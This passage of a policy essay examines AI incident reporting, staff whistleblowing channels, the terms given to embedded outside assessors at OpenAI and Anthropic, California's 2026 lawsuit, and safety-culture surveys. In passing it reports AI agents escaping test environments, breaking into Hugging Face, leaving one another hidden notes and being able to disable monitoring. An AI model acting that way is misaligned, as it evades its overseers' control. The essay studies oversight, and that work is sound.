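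Hospitals' experience supports some of this, since they collected more reports than they could investigate. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. The objection about deadlines is also easy to answer, because a company can send what it knows at first and explain the cause later, as the European code already allows.

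Whether companies would file too many reports depends on the threshold for reporting. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit from November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 20 companies each reported 80 such events a year, the total would be 1,600, less than 2% of the reports NASA's aviation system received in 2023. A small expert staff could read them all. A duty to report every odd line in a model's summary would produce far more reports, and the Forum's objection would then be strong.

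The first argument for wider reporting is that outsiders currently know little about AI incidents. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent incident databases. AI has several such databases, but volunteers and campaigners supply most of the entries in the best-known ones, and these entries often lack the details needed to learn from an incident.

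A single reporting channel is also unlikely to capture everything. American agencies learn about pesticide injuries from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments, because no single group sees all the harm. Similarly, in the incidents of 2026, Hugging Face, a wiki moderator and outside researchers each knew something about OpenAI's agents that the company had not told the public.

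Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of incident reporting, learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them, and find that few systems achieve both. A government may therefore need separate systems, as in American aviation, where a regulator runs the compulsory one and an agency that cannot punish anyone runs the voluntary one. Regulators can also have a selfish reason not to ask for reports, if many incidents would make them look bad.

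The Forum also wants a compulsory channel for serious incidents and a voluntary one for early warnings. It differs from Wei and Heim mainly on who would run the voluntary channel. The Forum's own channel belongs to the companies, which can decide what to share and with whom. Their judgement has not been reliable so far. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki because it resembled cases the company had already described.

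### Where can staff go if they distrust their managers?

Employees can sometimes report what their company would rather keep private. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally updates the person who made it within 30 days. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of the company's safety policies. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.

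An AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or others, so the researcher with the odd summary would have one. OpenAI would prefer her to raise it in ordinary discussions, because such questions depend on a lot of context. If that fails or she feels unable to do so, she can go to the Compliance team or use an "Integrity Line", which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance staff and specialists then review whether the right people have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for completing it.

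The reviewers' question is useful for some failures. The people who restarted OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in early July did not know what another team had seen in May, and a review like this might have told them. The question is less useful when well-informed people make a dangerous decision. NASA's managers had heard the engineers' objections the evening before the Challenger launch, so their decision to launch might have passed such a review.

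Staff can also report concerns outside the company. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to any government authority without notifying the company first, and that it will not tolerate retaliation for good-faith reports. Its policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety problems, but lists media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures as misconduct. EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

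California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, but much dangerous behaviour by models breaks no law.

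Internal reporting carries risks even where a policy forbids retaliation. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but if only four people read the logs of a training run, the details of the report may be enough to identify its author. Managers also learn from the report that someone is unhappy, which makes it harder for the reporter to remain anonymous if she later goes to the authorities. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes honest feedback and performance management. An employee who gets a poor review three months after raising a concern would struggle to prove that it was retaliation.

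### Four assessors inside OpenAI

An outside assessor with working access could notice problems without an employee having to take these risks. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

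| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems |

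Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone will not reveal. Apollo therefore called in September for outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

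Apollo Research accepted more limited terms in November. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The researchers can examine relevant code, data and training results, and send their own questions to unfinished versions of a model. Apollo can suggest employees for them to speak to, but OpenAI makes the selection, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

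Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

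This rule is partly justified because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, but it will make it harder to answer the questions left open by METR and Redwood's investigation of July's break-in. Investigators often have little besides people's memories and messages to show who knew about a warning and when. According to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the group of researchers who reconstructed the wiki incident, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

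Transluce has tighter limits, which it sets out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. During a six-week visit beginning in early December, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited chains of thought. They can request more access and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused, but they may not publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

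The July attack came mostly from an unreleased prototype. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed the same tendencies in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee, but under these terms it might not be able to tell the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is taking no payment except computing resources, equipment and workspace, and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

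### The critics and OpenAI's answer

The main complaint is that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September statement an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already committed to much more. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Both have a dispute with the company, but they saw the negotiations from inside.

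The dismissals may make employees say less to assessors, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation. Mowshowitz reports that the three apparently lost their jobs for sharing information improperly in an outside safety project. An employee who has read the Raising Concerns Policy knows that she can speak freely to a government but could be disciplined for speaking freely to METR.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors see and has given each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come from the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to Mowshowitz, The Information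 reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models, tests and monitors, but the incidents of 2026 also depended on who warned whom. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and no law forced OpenAI to invite them.

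OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they do not explain why Altman promised more two months earlier.

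### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with at least one assessor. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

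Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined removals, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the removed content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

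The difference in subject matter is as important as the difference in access. METR can examine Anthropic's conduct, including how the company handles incidents, but at OpenAI it will assess one training run. An Anthropic employee who notices something odd can mention it informally to an assessor, if she believes the encouragement to do so is sincere.

Anthropic gives outsiders three levels of access. Only METR has the highest, and most others get much less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Because METR's access is exceptional, comparing its terms with Transluce's makes Anthropic look a little better than it should.

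The objection to the METR arrangement that Anthropic will find hardest to answer is that the team is too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their reading to AI agents, even though they were examining less than three weeks of activity. Six people can still find serious problems, but if they report none, readers will learn little about the parts of the company they had no time to examine.

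Both companies also choose their own assessors, and both sought significant control over publication before they reached these agreements, according to Reuters. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR now works at both companies on different terms. If its reports on Anthropic include facts that it could not have published about OpenAI, readers will be able to see what kind of information the narrower terms keep from them.

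### What California alleges about OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

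California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct.

These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's published account confirms that its staff missed warnings, but does not establish that they did so because the company prioritized growth. Poor communication between teams would also explain much of what happened. To prove its claim about culture, the state would need evidence such as messages showing that managers knew of a danger and put the schedule first.

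OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. Other companies do have the same problem, as Anthropic's test failures showed, but that would not excuse any false assurances OpenAI gave.

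The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with publicly available material and a few dozen redacted communications, and by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew of. If the figure of more than 80 losses of control is right, OpenAI has told the public about only a fraction of them. Some may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

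The lawsuit also shows how accountability can discourage openness. Bonta's evidence includes information OpenAI chose to disclose, such as October's report about agents that could disable monitoring. Lawyers at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer. But OpenAI is also being sued for allegedly withholding information, so publishing less carries legal risk too. The state sued under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which companies cannot satisfy simply by reporting what SB 53 requires.

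### How aviation and nuclear power do it

Pilots and nuclear plant operators know more precisely where a report will go and what will happen to them. An airline pilot can report a near miss to NASA, which serves the whole industry and cannot punish her. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems run by a non-regulator. A nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and file a written report on many lesser events within 60 days. The commission publishes these reports, while the industry's own institute, INPO, reviews plants confidentially.

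No organisation handles incident reports for AI as NASA does for aviation. California's emergency office comes closest, since it receives reports from companies and the public but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. However, SB 53 lets it pass reports to other state agencies, so companies cannot count on the separation between reporting and enforcement that pilots have. The Forum's channel is limited to a handful of companies, and individual researchers cannot use it to contact their counterparts at other companies. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the first company to notice had warned the others in time, they could have checked their own tests, much as a shared warning might have saved TWA Flight 514.

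People who report incidents also have weaker protection in AI. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can avoid a fine or suspension. Nuclear workers can take a concern directly to the regulator, and federal law forbids their employer from retaliating. SB 53 gives some AI staff similar protection from retaliation, but nobody offers them leniency for their own mistakes. An engineer who left a sandbox open and reported it would have to rely on her employer to treat her fairly.

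The industries differ most in who can compel a correction. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft. The nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom after INPO's criticism had failed to change it. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size, and must persuade a court to obtain more. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models because it can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, though these powers may not cover a model that never reaches the market.

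Embedded assessors cannot order an AI company to change its conduct. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an agency that can give a bank such orders. METR can publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, or someone with authority over it, will act on them.

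## How can anyone tell whether a team's safety culture is sound?

METR's six assessors at Anthropic can read the incident reports staff have filed, but concerns that people kept to themselves leave no record. The assessors would have to ask staff about those. Hospitals have surveyed their staff with standard questionnaires about safety climate for more than twenty years.

### What the questionnaires ask

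*The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* describes a survey developed from one for airline crews. Researchers had found that most airline accidents came from failures in how crews worked together, such as poor leadership or not speaking up. The hospital version has 60 items and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Staff answer each item on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly".

Seven of the items measure safety climate in the narrow sense, and *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate* reproduces them. Two are "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" and "In this unit, it is difficult to discuss errors". The others cover whether the unit handles errors properly and learns from them, whether colleagues encourage people to report concerns, whether staff know where to take a safety question, and whether they get useful feedback on their own work.

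According to *Opportunities for improvement in nursing homes*, the five answers are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and researchers reverse the scale for negative statements. A nurse who slightly agrees that errors are difficult to discuss gets 25 points for that item, not 75. Her score is the average across the items. *Determining the psychometric properties of safety attitudes questionnaire in NICUs* treats a score above 75 as a positive attitude, which means agreeing more than slightly on average.

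An average score can hide the person an assessor most needs to hear from. If nine members of a team give the best possible answers and the tenth gives the worst, the team scores 90 out of 100, even though the tenth may be the only one who has tried to report something.

Averages across a whole organisation hide even more, because answers can vary widely between teams. The questionnaire's developers surveyed 10,843 staff in 203 hospital units and clinics in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. One in five said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with a patient's care, but the share ranged from none in some units to half in others. An AI company should therefore look at its results team by team, although members of a team of five may reasonably doubt that their answers are anonymous.

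### Do the scores predict accidents?

The best-known evidence from ordinary workplaces is a 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, which statistically summarized many studies. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about -0.39. The correlation was only about -0.14 when the researchers used each worker's own view of the climate instead of the group's shared view.

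If the stronger figure is right and both measures follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 teams with a below-average climate would have more accidents than the average team. With the weaker figure, about 54 would, which is barely better than chance. A manager's predictions would be slightly less accurate in practice, because Christian and colleagues corrected their estimates for measurement error. A low score is a good reason to visit a team, but it isn't enough to conclude that the team is dangerous.

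Many studies in this field ask about climate and past accidents at the same time, so an accident may have lowered the climate score. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. In a study published in 2000, the organisational psychologist Dov Zohar measured climate first, in 53 work groups at a manufacturing company, and then counted minor injuries over the following five months. Groups with a better climate had fewer injuries, even after he allowed for differences in how risky the work was. This is good evidence that climate can predict accidents, though only for small, frequent injuries in one company.

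Hospital results are more mixed. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies, about 26 of which found fewer adverse events where safety culture scores were higher. But a study could count as positive even if only some of its many comparisons showed this. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant relationship, while a 2017 review of workplace culture more broadly did find one.

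Some of the strongest correlations between safety culture scores and patient outcomes come from the smallest studies. Among seven Minnesota hospitals, those with higher scores for teamwork across units had fewer infections after colon surgery, but the correlation (-0.96) is too strong to trust from so few hospitals. A study of 52 American hospitals, with nearly 58,000 patients, found no relationship between overall safety climate scores and deaths or complications, though complications were rarer where staff reported better communication with doctors. In 20 Norwegian hospitals, patients were more likely to die within a week of admission where the safety climate was worse.

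Other studies are weak because the same people supplied the data on both culture and errors. Hafezi, Babaii and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency*, asked 338 Iranian nurses about culture and adverse events. Nurses who gave better scores for management support and two other aspects of culture were less likely to report medication errors, with odds ratios of 0.71 to 0.76 (1 would mean no relationship). But nurses who are happy with their hospital may simply remember fewer errors. Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, used patients' records instead to count adverse events in two Norwegian hospital departments. The department with the lower culture scores had fewer adverse events. Two departments are weak evidence, but the result shows that ranking teams by culture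 score can be misleading.

The timing is also a problem in hospitals. Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017), in *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, matched surveys with safety ratings from similar periods, so they could not establish which came first. In a Swiss study of 132 units, nurses estimated how many adverse events had happened in the previous year, so the events came before the climate survey. The developers of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire do mention that the Michigan intensive care units with the best scores went on to have the fewest bloodstream infections, citing a personal message from Peter Pronovost, who led the Michigan project.

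In an American study of 62 emergency units, better safety climate scores were not associated with fewer preventable adverse events, but they were associated with more near misses caught in time (rate ratio 1.79, interval 1.06 to 3.03). Staff in the higher-scoring units may be better at stopping errors, or more willing to write them down. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity when her better-led units recorded more errors.

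### Silbey's objection

The Swiss study found no relationship between climate scores and any of six kinds of harm, but it found more medication errors, bloodstream infections and pneumonia where nurses had to ration care. A hospital that only surveyed attitudes could have missed the shortage of nurses.

Susan Silbey, who co-wrote the study of Eastern University's laboratories, made a broader version of this argument in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). After an accident, people often blame a poor safety culture. But they usually infer the poor culture from the accident, and would not have drawn the same conclusion about the same staff if nothing had gone wrong, so the explanation is circular.

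Silbey also objected to what people mean by culture when they try to improve it. They tend to measure the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, which draws attention away from unequal power, internal conflicts and competing legitimate interests. A questionnaire can show that a junior researcher is afraid to stop a training run, but it is less likely to show who set the deadline, who would lose a bonus, or whether the safety team had enough people to read the logs.

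Kroll and colleagues apply this warning to AI, citing Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture "like an operating system to be installed". In their view, culture affects which actions staff regard as possible and legitimate, but cannot by itself make them happen. For example, culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster. If managers reopen that question every time, the junior pilot has little real authority.

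Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning people to look for the worst that could happen, but they cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the group treated it as a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision, and without these mainly helps the company look careful.

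### Why keep the concept?

Zohar, who introduced safety climate as a measure in 1980, would say that the measure already takes managers' power into account. In his account, people form their view of the climate by watching what their managers reward when safety conflicts with speed. If an engineer says that her manager ignores safety when a launch is late, she is describing the manager's conduct as well as her own attitude. Beus and colleagues found that workers' perceptions of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of a climate survey.

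Defenders can also answer the charge of circularity, because a researcher who measures safety climate before an accident, as in Zohar's 2000 study, does not infer it from the accident. The concept need not excuse managers either. INSAG's account of safety culture, for example, starts with what managers must provide.

These replies work well against Silbey's criticism of the concept, but less well against her criticism of how people use it. A company that gets a low score can send staff on a course or postpone a deadline, and the course is cheaper. Culture and resources are also hard to separate in the data. In one American study that Vikan and colleagues reviewed, workload, staff turnover and the mix of skills were all strongly correlated with safety culture scores.

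A survey of safety culture at an AI company is more useful if it covers resources and authority as well as attitudes. For example, "In the past six months, a safety concern delayed work on my team" is a stronger survey item than "I feel able to raise concerns". People can still answer it dishonestly, but an assessor can check their answers against the team's schedule.

### What outsiders have measured at AI companies

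The most prominent attempt to compare AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Seven experts graded the companies using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

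Anthropic received the best grade for governance, a B. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, failed.

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Meta's case shows why the track record matters. The panel thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

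Outsiders have difficulty judging a team's track record because they mostly hear about a reporting culture after it has failed. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for three weeks and a team at the company had noticed, but the experts had no way of knowing this. Low grades can reflect how little a company publishes as much as how it behaves. The Institute says that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have yet to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. The index is useful for comparing what companies promise and disclose, but it cannot measure how a team responds when a researcher finds an odd line in a summary.

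Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples of what would indicate one. In such a company, leaders explain the safety framework to staff. Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks, and those who assess the risks have enough independence to do so honestly. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. They use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

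This sensible list covers authority and incentives as well as attitudes. But the code offers these only as examples and sets no minimum score. A company could point to a speech by its chief executive and a survey it had designed itself. The survey would be more informative if the company asked the same questions every year and let an outsider collect the answers.

### The survey of silent AI workers

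In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a communications agency, published a survey of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

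The headline is stronger than the survey question can support. The agency asked about concerns over safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who let an inflated sales figure pass would count alongside someone who hid a dangerous behaviour. The result also depends heavily on who took part. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. If 20% of them answer the survey but only 2% of the others do, 60 of the 74 respondents, or 81%, will have kept quiet, although the true figure is 30%. These numbers are invented, but people with a grievance often have more reason to reply.

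The 82% should not be used as an estimate of how common silence is until someone has checked how many people the agency asked, where they worked and how it found them. The reasons respondents gave are plausible, and former employees of AI companies have described similar pressures, but that testimony does not make the percentage more accurate.

### Four signs worth counting

An assessor who distrusts both grades and surveys can look at what a company does with its incidents. Four signs are practical to count, though each of them can mislead:

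1. **The share of incidents that staff find before outsiders do.** Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did, which was a bad sign. But a company can improve this figure by recording trivial cases. If staff find 8 out of 10 serious incidents, the share is 80%. If they also record 90 trivial ones, it rises to 98%, and outsiders still found the same two serious incidents. The share will also look good if outsiders have no means of finding anything. An assessor should therefore count only incidents above a fixed level of severity.
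2. **The time from discovery to report.** OpenAI improved on this measure in September. But the clock starts only when somebody notices, so a company that discovers its incidents late can still look prompt. It should give the time from event to discovery as well, and say how many cases are still waiting.
3. **The share of reports that led to a change.** Surgeons complained that they never heard what their reports had achieved, and this figure would tell them. But a reminder email counts as a change if the company wants it to. A low share can also be healthy, since very few of the reports NASA receives lead to an alert. An assessor could pick a few reports at random and check, some months later, whether the repair still works.
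4. **Objections that managers overruled with written reasons.** A written reason shows that somebody considered the objection and is willing to answer for the decision. But a company with no overruled objections may have managers who listen or staff who have given up objecting. The reasons may also be boilerplate. The company should therefore publish the number of objections that succeeded too, and whether any of them delayed a launch.

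Managers should not tie bonuses to any of these figures, because a team can look safer by filing fewer reports. The figures are more useful for tracking one team over time than for ranking teams, which do different work and face different risks.

An assessor with enough access could also pick a few unusual events from the logs and trace what happened to each, much as Huising and Silbey's observers did with safety questions at Eastern University. The assessor would ask who saw the event, whom they told, who could have stopped the work, and why that person did or did not. Ten cases would be too few for a reliable percentage, but they would show who had the power to act on a warning, which a questionnaire about attitudes can easily miss.
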